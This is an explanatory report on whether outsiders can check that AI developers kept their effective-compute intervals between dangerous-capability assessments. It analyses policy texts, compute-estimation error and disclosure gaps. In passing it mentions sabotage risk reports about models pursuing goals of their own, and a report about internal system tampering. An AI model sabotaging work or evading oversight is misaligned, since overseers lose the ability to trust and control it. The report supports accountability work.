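# Checking from outside whether an AI developer exceeded its effective-compute interval between safety assessments

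## Effective compute and the promise to reassess

Effective compute measures how much has gone into training an AI model. It combines the amount of computation with the gains from better training methods, so doubling either one doubles the total. From 2023, three of the leading AI developers used it to set the interval between rounds of safety testing. They wrote that they would test again, or aimed to, each time effective compute had grown by a fixed factor, which was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. All three have since dropped the factor. People outside the companies have had little means of checking whether the developers kept to it while it was in force.

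The tests look for dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon or to automate a serious cyberattack. A full round takes a lot of work, and developers keep producing new versions of their models, so they need a rule for deciding when the last result no longer covers the current model. That rule can matter a great deal. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Such a pause depends on somebody noticing in time that the models are nearing that level.

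### Counting what went into a model

Training a model consists of additions and multiplications, each called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. For the largest models, this total exceeds 10^25.

Training compute alone understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, such as better network designs or cleaner data. The algorithmic multiplier measures this gain. If a developer's new methods achieve with one FLOP what its old methods achieved with two, the multiplier is two. Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier. It equals the compute that the old methods would have needed for the same performance.

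"Old" has to refer to something definite. Here it refers to the baseline model, the last model that went through a comprehensive assessment (a full round of dangerous-capability testing, as opposed to a quick preliminary check). The effective-compute multiple then compares a new model with that baseline:

effective-compute multiple = (training compute of the new model ÷ training compute of the baseline model) × algorithmic multiplier

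Suppose the baseline model took 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer then trains a new model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods that are twice as efficient. The old methods would have needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match its performance, so effective compute has grown fourfold. If the developer promised to reassess at every fourfold increase, it must now do so. An outsider who knew only the FLOP figures would see a twofold increase and conclude that no assessment was due.

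The choice of baseline matters as much as the arithmetic. If a developer assesses a model and then trains three more without assessing them, each with twice the effective compute of the one before, the third has only twice the effective compute of the second but eight times that of the last assessed model.

Anthropic's own estimates show how much the multiplier can contribute. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company estimated that training compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between about 2018 and May 2024. It estimated that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8 a year and, informally, that improvements made after the main training run contributed another factor of 3. Together these make a factor of about 35 a year. At these rates, a developer would take between eleven and twelve months to quadruple its training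 compute. Its effective compute would quadruple in under seven months with better algorithms included, and in under five with post-training improvements included as well. An observer who knew the training FLOP exactly but nothing else could therefore put the due date for the next assessment five to seven months too late.

### What the three developers promised

Anthropic's promise was the most exact. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, on 19 September 2023, and kept a fourfold interval in it through version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Under that version staff first ran a preliminary assessment, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions sufficed:

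- The model showed "4x or more in Effective Compute" on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Elicitation means drawing more out of a model, for example by better prompting or by software that lets it use tools.

Anthropic explained that the second condition used calendar time because the company did not yet have a metric for improvements of this sort. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could also call for a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. A model that fell below the standard needed no further testing. For a model that met it, testing and the decision that followed should "ideally" have finished within about a month. The multiple therefore helped determine whether a model received a comprehensive assessment at all. Anthropic itself estimated effective compute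 from test performance, using a method that it called an open research question.

The calendar condition was originally three months. Anthropic lengthened it to six in version 2.0, on 15 October 2024, saying that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. In a review of its first year under the policy, published at the same time and still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval ended. It added that the interval had been ambiguously defined and that the extra days had made for better tests. It also conceded that in one domain it had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" required by the first policy, a margin between the tested model and the danger level.

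Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting that it missed a date by three days, which is a trivial overrun. But the review gives no figure for how much effective compute had grown between assessments, so a reader could not have used it to check the fourfold condition.

Google DeepMind stated its intention less firmly than Anthropic. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. The evaluations were early warning tests, each with a pass mark meant to flag a dangerous capability level before the next round was due, so a longer gap between rounds required an earlier warning. The laboratory described the framework as exploratory and aimed to have it in operation by early 2025. A breach is harder to establish than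 under Anthropic's text because a developer that overshoots the interval has only missed an aim, and before early 2025 Google DeepMind could fairly answer that the framework was not yet running.

OpenAI set the shortest interval and worded it the most loosely. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, the company promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability before, during and after training. It named two events that would call for evaluations: a major algorithmic breakthrough and a ">2x effective compute increase". It did not specify a baseline, so the increase could be measured from the last evaluation, the last released model or the start of the current training run. OpenAI also set no deadline for running the evaluations after either event.

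### What replaced the multiples

OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger in *Preparedness Framework Version 2*, dated 15 April 2025. Testing is now tied mainly to deployments. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any agentic system (one that acts on its own over many steps) that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", even if only staff use it, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI can also select a checkpoint for testing during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. None of the twelve entries in the change log records the removal of the twofold trigger. In explaining the revision as a whole, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. If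 so, growth in training compute has become a poorer guide to when a model needs testing, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason for dropping the trigger.

OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new Californian and European rules. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the new document, models undergo evaluations before deployment, and the finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the Preparedness Framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites internal evaluations and expert assessments for the company's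 conclusion that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and certain internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those it has already analysed in public. In the second case, it has 30 days from that determination to publish.

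Anthropic explained the rewrite by a collective action problem, arguing that a developer that pauses alone may let rivals with weaker protections set the pace. That argument concerns promises to hold back until safeguards are ready, and it has no obvious bearing on when to run an assessment. In version 3.4, Anthropic still uses effective compute to explain what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would mean. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold "effective scaleup", then a year at double pace would bring roughly 81-fold. The concept now helps define a danger level, but the company schedules assessments by date and by its own findings.

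Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is an example of how such findings are worded. In it, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company described the stronger one as a "noticeable improvement", though a smaller leap than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had been. A reader learns the order of the models and gets a rough description in words of the size of the steps.

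Google's current approach also depends on the developer's own finding. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally. For later versions of the model, it runs "material capability change assessments", which compare the new version with the last one that was fully assessed. Staff consider the model's provenance, size, modality (whether it handles text, images or sound) and scores on general benchmarks. Google carries out another full assessment only if the model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if it also believes the change could undermine its earlier case that the risks were acceptable. Of the factors staff consider, only size is directly linked to training compute, and the framework sets no multiple of size that triggers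 a full assessment.

### What remains to check

Replacing a promise does not settle whether the developer kept it. Anthropic's fourfold interval stood for more than two years and OpenAI's twofold trigger for almost sixteen months, and on the public record no outsider has checked either one against compute figures. Changing the text was not in itself a breach. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal view of version 3.0, Holden Karnofsky expected some readers to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", but noted that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Anyone judging compliance must therefore judge each model by the wording in force at the time. For example, a four-month gap between assessments would have exceeded Anthropic's time limit in the summer of 2024 but been within it a year later.

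The newer triggers are harder to check in one respect. Whether a new model had four times the effective compute of the baseline is a matter of fact, whatever the company wrote down, and an outsider with the right figures could show that the company was wrong. Anthropic's present duty to publish between reports begins when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly more capable. If it never makes that determination, the duty never arises, and a critic can argue only that it should have. The contrast is limited because the developer also chose the tests and method behind the old multiple, but an outsider could still try to recompute a disputed number.

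Checking has become easier in another respect, because anyone can tell from publication dates, without knowing any FLOP figures, whether Anthropic issued a Risk Report within six months of the last one. But the deadline stays the same however quickly a company scales up its models. A company that trains a far larger model in the second month can meet the deadline by reporting at the end of the period, just like one that trains nothing, and the company itself decides whether to tell the public about the model sooner.

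Regulation may also bring back compute intervals. According to GovAI, voluntary frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for frontier AI laws in California and New York. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may use training compute to define the trigger points for their lighter evaluations. A developer that does so will again have a numerical interval to keep.

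## What an outsider must know, and how precisely

In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Claude Opus 4, and concluded that its policy did not require a new round of testing. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the reason in one sentence: Opus 4.1 "does not meet either criterion relative to Claude Opus 4". The criteria were the fourfold and six-month conditions. Anthropic ran some automated tests anyway.

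A calendar is enough to check the six-month criterion. Anthropic published its system card for Opus 4 in May, so six months had almost certainly not passed. The fourfold criterion is harder, because Anthropic named the baseline model but gave no FLOP figure, algorithmic multiplier or measured multiple alongside the statement. To test it, an outsider would need to know:

- which model was the baseline, and when Anthropic assessed it;
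- the training compute of both models;
- the algorithmic multiplier between them;
- the date on which the new model crossed the fourfold line, if it did.

### The baseline and the date of crossing

An outsider who picks the wrong baseline will calculate the wrong multiple and may also apply the wrong limit. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if an assessment had placed a model just below a danger threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the "default" fourfold increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were in place.

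The date matters because Anthropic ideally allowed one month for testing, starting when a model crossed the line, and planned to track effective compute during pre-training, the long main phase of training. Suppose a run lasts four months and ends at eight times the baseline's effective compute. If the chips work at a steady pace, the model crosses the fourfold line after two months, and Anthropic should ideally finish testing it by the end of the third, while training is still going on. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual training run for leading models at two to four months, so a four-month run is realistic. Because a model can cross the line during training, its release date gives only the latest possible date of crossing.

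Some models have no release date because they stay inside the company. Anthropic's preliminary assessments covered "new and existing models", with no exception for unreleased ones. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent 9.6% of its 2024 research and development compute budget on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of spending rather than of FLOP, and they do not show that any unreleased model was large, but the remaining spending could easily have included a large run that outsiders never heard about.

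### Two readings of the multiple

Effective compute can be calculated from what went into a model or from how well the model performs. On the input reading, the multiple K is the formula already given, in symbols:

K = (C_new ÷ C_base) × A

C_new is the new model's training compute, C_base is the baseline's, and A is the algorithmic multiplier. The ninefold "effective scaleup" in Anthropic's version 3.4 is a product of this kind.

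The performance reading comes from a footnote to version 2.2. There Anthropic defined an increase of K as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". To calculate K on this definition, a developer would:

1. choose test datasets and decide how much weight each one gets;
2. train models of several sizes with the baseline's methods, and plot their scores against their compute;
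3. score the new model on the same datasets;
4. find the compute at which the plotted curve reaches that score, and divide it by the baseline's compute.

This procedure does not use C_new, the new model's training compute, so knowing it exactly would not help an outsider calculate K. The outsider would need the datasets, their weights and the curve. Anthropic planned to use "a weighted aggregation of datasets" on subjects such as coding and science, but the policy did not list the datasets or give their weights. The company also expected to explore different methods, and perhaps to replace the metric, so an outsider would need to know which method it had used for which model.

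The weights given to each capability alone can determine whether an assessment is due. Suppose a new model's gain in coding is equivalent to a sixfold scale-up of the baseline, and its gain in science to a twofold scale-up. If the developer takes a geometric average with equal weights, K is about 3.5 and no assessment is due. Counting coding double raises K to about 4.2, which makes an assessment due.

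The result also depends heavily on the slope of the curve. Developers often measure performance by loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. Suppose that the part of the loss that further training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is effective compute. Quadrupling the compute, which is the whole assessment interval, then removes less than 7% of that part. If the true exponent is −0.04, the same improvement takes 5.7 times the compute.

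The two readings agree if A is whatever factor makes the performance equal, but that factor varies with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function f(C), defined so that new methods with compute C ÷ f(C) perform as well as old methods with compute C. The paper compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The right value of A is therefore f at the compute that the old methods would need to match the new model. If effective compute has grown, that compute is larger than the baseline's, and the developer has probably never trained the old methods at that scale, so it has to extrapolate. The problem may be milder between successive Transformers,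 since the refinements since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave much the same gain at every scale, though they tested them only in very small models.

A FLOP count gives a lower bound on the input reading. If the new methods are at least as efficient as the old, A is at least one, so K is at least C_new ÷ C_base. A FLOP ratio above four would then refute a developer's claim that it stayed under the fourfold threshold, but a lower ratio would not settle it.

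The footnote also affects models like Opus 4.1, because it refers to the performance of a pretrained model, and Anthropic left later improvements to the six-month condition. If a developer upgrades a model without repeating the pre-training, the footnote's K stays close to one however much the model improves. But the criterion refers to automated tests in risk-relevant domains, which Anthropic could equally run on the finished model. An outsider would have to ask whether Anthropic had tested the pretrained model or the finished one.

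### What counts as training compute

C depends on which compute is counted, and there is no agreed rule. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives two reasons for counting only pre-training: scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and performance, describe pre-training compute, and fine-tuning used little compute by comparison. The second reason has dated quickly. Erben and colleagues estimated that supervised fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's Llama 3 405B, but that the Chinese company DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 to post-training. The research institute Epoch AI adds that different kinds of training turn compute into capability at different rates, so a single total combines amounts that aren't comparable.

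Most of the disagreement concerns five kinds of computation:

- Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Producing the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. For AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, Erben and colleagues put the search for a single move at 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training on that move at 10^11, about 540 times less. They would count both.
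- Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has generated. Erben and colleagues would leave out the cost of generating it, because a developer can reuse the data for other models. They acknowledge that a recital of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to include.
- Distillation, in which a "teacher" model's outputs serve to train another model. They would count the computation the teacher performs for this particular student, but not the computation that went into training the teacher.
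- Discarded runs. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a statement of the industry's position, excludes them on the ground that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree. The amounts are large: *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) contains an estimate that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.
- Combined models. Suppose a developer joins ten networks, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, and trains the result a little further. The Frontier Model Forum would count all the computation, which gives at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives about 10^25.

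For checking an interval, which rule the developer uses to count compute matters less than whether it uses the same one for both models. If the final run is the same share of development compute for both, the ratio between them is the same with or without the discarded runs. But if total development compute was 1.2 times the final run for one model and 4 times for the other, a ratio of 4 between final runs could mean a ratio of 13 or 1.2 between totals, depending on which model had the larger multiple. Reinforcement learning has probably caused a real difference of this sort between models. If a baseline used 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and almost nothing else, and its successor used 3 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the successor has three times the baseline's compute under a rule that counts only pre-training and four times under one that also counts reinforcement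 learning.

The multiplier A has to follow the same counting rule as the FLOP figures. If a developer leaves the compute used to generate synthetic data out of C_new, the benefit of the data shows up as better performance per counted FLOP, which raises A. The product is unaffected as long as the developer also leaves that compute out when measuring A. An outsider who combines one organisation's FLOP figures with another's estimate of algorithmic progress cannot be sure that both follow the same rule, and may count the same gain twice or miss it.

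Small omissions can also change the verdict when a developer is close to the limit. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, and Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking items that together make up less than 20%. If a developer used the full allowance for the new model and none of it for the baseline, a reported ratio of 4 would really be 4.2 under the Forum's rule and 5 under Erben and colleagues' rule.

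### How the errors combine

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, grades each entry by how far off it might be. The true value is meant to fall within a factor of 3 of the estimate 90% of the time for entries graded "confident", within a factor of 10 for "likely", and within a factor of 31 for "speculative", which is GPT-4's grade. Some "confident" entries are much more accurate than a factor of 3, because the grade also covers entries based on figures that developers report outright.

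K is a product of factors, so its errors are easiest to combine as logarithms. An error of a factor of 3 is a spread of log₁₀ 3, or 0.48. If the errors for the two models are independent and roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, the squares of the spreads add. The combined spread is √(0.48² + 0.48²), about 0.67, or a factor of 4.7. An estimated multiple of 4 therefore has a 90% range of about 0.85 to 19, even if the outsider knows the multiplier exactly. The new model could have less effective compute than the baseline, or almost five times as much as the interval allows.

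If the outsider knows the multiplier only to within a factor of 2, the range widens slightly, to between about 0.7 and 22, because the compute figures already account for most of the uncertainty. Even a factor of 2 may be optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues got 21.7 when they multiplied together the gains from individual improvements, but the improvements in combination gave only 7.9. A developer or critic who calculated A by multiplying the separate gains would have overstated it by a factor of 2.7.

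Errors shared by both estimates cancel in the ratio. An analyst who assumes the same utilisation for both training runs still gets the right ratio if that assumption is wrong by the same factor for each. If the two errors have a correlation of one half, the range around 4 narrows to between 1.3 and 12. Mixing methods adds error. Erben and colleagues found that estimates from hardware use and from model design differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so using a different method for each model could turn a true ratio of 4 into 2.9 or 5.6.

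Figures from the developer would be much better, though still not exact. EU guidance accepts a margin of 30% on a reported figure. If two reported figures have a ratio of 4, the true ratio could be as low as 2.2 (4 × 0.7 ÷ 1.3), if the new model used 30% less compute than reported and the baseline 30% more. In the opposite case, it would be 7.4. These are outer limits rather than 90% ranges, which suits a check because the developer chooses the estimates and has a reason to overstate the baseline and understate the new model.

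### Which claims could be refuted

An outsider can refute a developer's claim that it stayed within its interval only if the whole range around the outsider's estimate lies above the limit. The table shows how large the estimated effective-compute multiple must be for that to happen, for each of the three intervals that developers adopted. The first three rows use 90% ranges, and the last two use outer limits.

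| What the outsider knows | Twofold (OpenAI) | Fourfold (Anthropic) | Sixfold (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each compute figure within 10x, multiplier exactly | 52 | 104 | 156 |
| Each compute figure within 3x, multiplier exactly | 9.5 | 19 | 28 |
| Each compute figure within 3x, multiplier within 2x | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Each compute figure within 30%, multiplier within 2x | 7.4 | 15 | 22 |
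| Each compute figure within 30%, multiplier exactly | 3.7 | 7.4 | 11 |

An outsider who knows compute to within a factor of 3 and the multiplier to within a factor of 2 could detect only a large breach of the fourfold interval, such as 22-fold growth. At the growth rates Anthropic estimated for compute and algorithms, effective compute takes about fifteen months to grow that much. A developer that had gone that long without a comprehensive assessment would also have broken Anthropic's calendar condition, which is easier to check. Rough compute estimates therefore help only when a developer scales up much faster than the trend.

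Confirming that a developer stayed within the interval is harder still. At the same precision, the estimated multiple would have to be below about 0.7, meaning the new model would have to appear to have less effective compute than the baseline. If the compute figures were accurate to within 30% and the multiplier were known exactly, an estimate below 2.2 would be enough to confirm that the developer stayed within the interval. An estimate between 2.2 and 7.4 would be inconclusive.

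By the same arithmetic, closer cases require more precision. An estimated multiple of 8, twice the limit, would refute the claim if the outsider knew both compute figures and the multiplier to within a factor of about 1.5. For an estimate of 5, the outsider would need to know all three to within about 14%. That is stricter than the EU's margin for compute alone, and the multiplier is the least certain of the three.

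An outsider who cannot measure the multiplier can still use the floor. If independent estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, a FLOP ratio above 19 would refute a claim to have stayed under fourfold on the input reading. If developers' figures are accurate to within 30%, a ratio above 7.4 would be enough. A critic could also refute a claim without any arithmetic by showing that the named baseline never received a comprehensive assessment.

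An outsider couldn't use any of these FLOP figures to refute a claim made on the performance reading, because the developer could reply, perhaps correctly, that the extra compute had improved performance on its chosen datasets less than the trend would suggest. To recompute K and dispute the number, outsiders would need the datasets, the weights, the scores and the baseline's curve. Anthropic stated only that the multiple was below four for Opus 4.1, so outsiders had no calculation to check.

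## What developers publish about compute and assessment dates

Anthropic published no FLOP figure for Opus 4, the baseline for the Opus 4.1 claim. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, nine of them about compute. Anthropic was scored on the Claude 4 family, which includes Opus 4, and met none of the nine.

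### Training compute

The nine indicators cover the compute of the final training run, the total including experiments, the length of the run, the hardware, the provider of the computers, energy, carbon emissions, water, and how the company divides its compute among teams. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, and the companies had a chance to correct the results. Anthropic did not submit a report on its own practices, so the researchers and an AI agent searched its public documents. A zero for Anthropic therefore means that neither the researchers nor the agent found enough public information to earn the point. The table shows results for eight of the companies.

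| Developer | Model | Compute indicators met, out of nine | FLOP of final run published |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 9 | Yes |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 9 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | No |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 2 | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 | No |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 1 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0 | No |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0 | No |

The three developers that promised effective-compute intervals are all in the lower half. Google's single point must be for naming its compute provider, because nine companies did that and only nine scored anything on compute. Knowing the provider doesn't help anyone calculate a multiple. Wan and colleagues also compared their results with Epoch AI's estimates and found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute.

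A compute disclosure that earns full marks could still be too imprecise to settle a close case. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a paper on what developers disclose from one release to the next, defines an indicator of the same name for the compute of the final run. The indicator requires a total covering all stages of training, an account of how the developer measured it, and a precision of one significant figure. Suppose a developer published 1 × 10^25 FLOP for its baseline and 4 × 10^25 for the successor. Before rounding, the baseline could have been between 0.95 and 1.5 × 10^25, and the successor between 3.5 and 4.5 × 10^25. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.7, and a reader could not tell whether training compute had quadrupled.

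Disclosure has declined since 2024. The average score on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall is an artefact, because the researchers replaced many of the indicators and made several of them stricter. But companies also cooperated less. According to the index's website (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. Several companies had first revealed their FLOP figures in these reports in 2024. AI21 Labs gave a figure of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for its 2024 entry and none for its 2025 entry, an omission that stricter scoring can't explain.

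Studies of Epoch AI's database of notable models, which covers far more developers, support the same conclusion. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) sorted the models by how much their developers revealed about environmental impact. It counted published training compute or downloadable weights as indirect disclosure, because either lets outsiders estimate that impact. By the first quarter of 2025, most notable models were in the "no disclosure" category and therefore had no published compute figure. The total share without a compute figure must have been larger than the share in that category, since downloadable weights counted as indirect disclosure even without a published FLOP total. Models with no disclosure accounted for 84% of language model use, measured by volume of text processed.

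Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses a February 2026 copy of the same database, makes the broader claim that recent American models "have not directly reported their training compute". IBM and Writer, both American, are exceptions, but the claim fits the leading developers. The report adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders would normally use those quantities to estimate the missing FLOP figure.

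OpenAI's disclosures became less complete over a few generations of models. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the company's documentation, OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper. It then published a substantial technical report on GPT-4 that left out the architecture, hardware and training compute. For later models, readers have had to piece together information from system cards, launch posts and model pages. The review concludes that incomplete disclosure makes comparisons between generations less reliable, and an effective-compute multiple is one such comparison.

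The details developers publish can be too vague to use. Epoch AI gives the examples of "months" of training time and "trillions" of data points. For many of the largest models, developers publish even less. Epoch AI has listed 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and it inferred the compute from benchmark scores where developers reported no details.

### Developers that release their weights

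Developers that release their model's weights for anyone to download usually reveal more about compute, though often not the total. DeepSeek disclosed how long its final training run took, what hardware it used, who supplied the computers and how it divided compute among its teams. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta, which all release weights, published the size of their training data. Anyone can count the parameters in a downloaded model, so outsiders have the two main inputs for a FLOP estimate.

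A company that releases its models' weights can still stop publishing other details about them. Meta gave detailed compute figures for Llama 3.1 in 2024, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that the company released no technical report for Llama 4. Meta's index score fell by 29 points, to about half its previous level. Developers that release weights still outscored the others on average in 2025, but Stanford CRFM places Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half of the 13 companies.

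Wan and colleagues take the range of scores, from none of the compute indicators to all of them, as evidence that openness is largely a company's choice. That is reasonable up to a point, but IBM risked less by disclosing than a frontier developer would. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. That model has 8 billion parameters, while the largest models whose developers still report a count have about a trillion. IBM's disclosure shows that a company can measure and publish its compute, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI could do so without harming their competitive position.

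### Efficiency gains, baselines and dates

None of the index's 100 indicators covers how much more efficient a company's training methods have become, which model served as the baseline for a safety assessment, or when the assessment took place. The two closest indicators cover which models a new model derives from and whether the company evaluated risks before release. A company could therefore score 100 without publishing enough for an outsider to calculate an effective-compute multiple.

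Developers voluntarily publish little about efficiency. Anthropic's estimate that better algorithms contribute a factor of 2.8 a year covers frontier models in general and does not measure the step from one Claude model to the next. To measure that step, outsiders would have to train models with both the old and new methods, and developers rarely release the code needed to do so. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, 80 of 95 notable models were released without training code, and only four had fully open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM released code that would let others train its model.

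Assessment dates are easier to approximate, because developers date their documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 is dated only "May 2025" on its cover, and the Opus 4.1 addendum only "August 2025", but a later correction to the Opus 4 card gives the addendum's release date as 5 August. The two publications were therefore 66 to 96 days apart, so six months could have passed between assessments only if Anthropic finished testing Opus 4 about three months or more before publishing the results. This reasoning would not work for a developer closer to its deadline, because a publication date gives only the latest possible date for the tests.

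Developers can also publish this information late. Google took so long to release a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it was keeping its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI. Until the card appeared, outsiders knew the release date but had no account of the safety tests.

Anthropic's newer Risk Reports give more information about dates. Each accounts for all the models the company had publicly released by a stated coverage date, which is no more than 30 days before publication. A reader can therefore tell which released models the company had considered and, to within a month, by when. But the reader can't tell from the coverage date when any particular model was tested.

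### Claims that a new model changed little

The Opus 4.1 addendum applied the fourfold condition by name. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that the addendum's conclusion made the whole round of policy testing optional. Anthropic gave precise results for the tests it ran anyway, but no similarly precise figure for the multiple that decided whether testing was compulsory. In those tests, Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% (±0.29 points) of prohibited requests, compared with 97.27% (±0.43 points) for Opus 4.

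In February 2026, while the fourfold condition was still in force, Anthropic (2026) described the dangerous-capability evaluations it ran on Claude Opus 4.6 as "mandated" by its policy. Fourfold or greater growth in effective compute, six months of accumulated improvements, or an order from the Responsible Scaling Officer could each have required them, so a reader cannot infer from the word how much effective compute had grown.

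Around the same time, Anthropic also had a commitment with a fixed baseline but no numerical threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report, which analyses the danger that a model might pursue goals of its own, for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. It said that ruling out a threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Outsiders can easily check whether a report exists, but if Anthropic released a model without one, they would have to judge whether that model "clearly" exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities.

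Since Anthropic dropped the multiple, it has compared new models with its strongest ones:

- Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that it "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so most outsiders could not test the two side by side. Opus 4.8 did improve on its own predecessor in most of the cybersecurity tests.
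- Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 24 July, the company found it "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, its most capable general-access model. Outsiders can use both models, so they can run public benchmarks on each and see whether the results agree.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5. On Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company describes it as not more capable than "our most advanced models", and as less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. The first comparison leaves the reader to guess which models it refers to, and the second depends on which tests the company chose and how many make "most".

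Outsiders can check statements like the one about Opus 5 more easily than a compute multiple, because they can measure capability without FLOP figures. But they can't repeat the whole comparison. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for others to reproduce their evaluations, so an outsider who got a different result on public benchmarks would not know whether the difference came from the models or the tests.

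Anthropic has also changed its baseline for comparison. It used to compare a new model with the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment, but under version 3.4 it compares a newly released model with every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Suppose the company assesses a strong model, then a weaker one with half its effective compute, and then releases a third with twice the effective compute of the strong one. The third model has four times the effective compute of the last assessed model, so the old rule would have required a new assessment. Under the new rule, Anthropic would also compare it with the strong model, which has half its effective compute, and would have to decide whether the difference in capability was significant. The new baseline is defensible because the company has already considered the stronger model's risks, but it also means that the analysis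 of one very capable model can cover a long series of later releases.

### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

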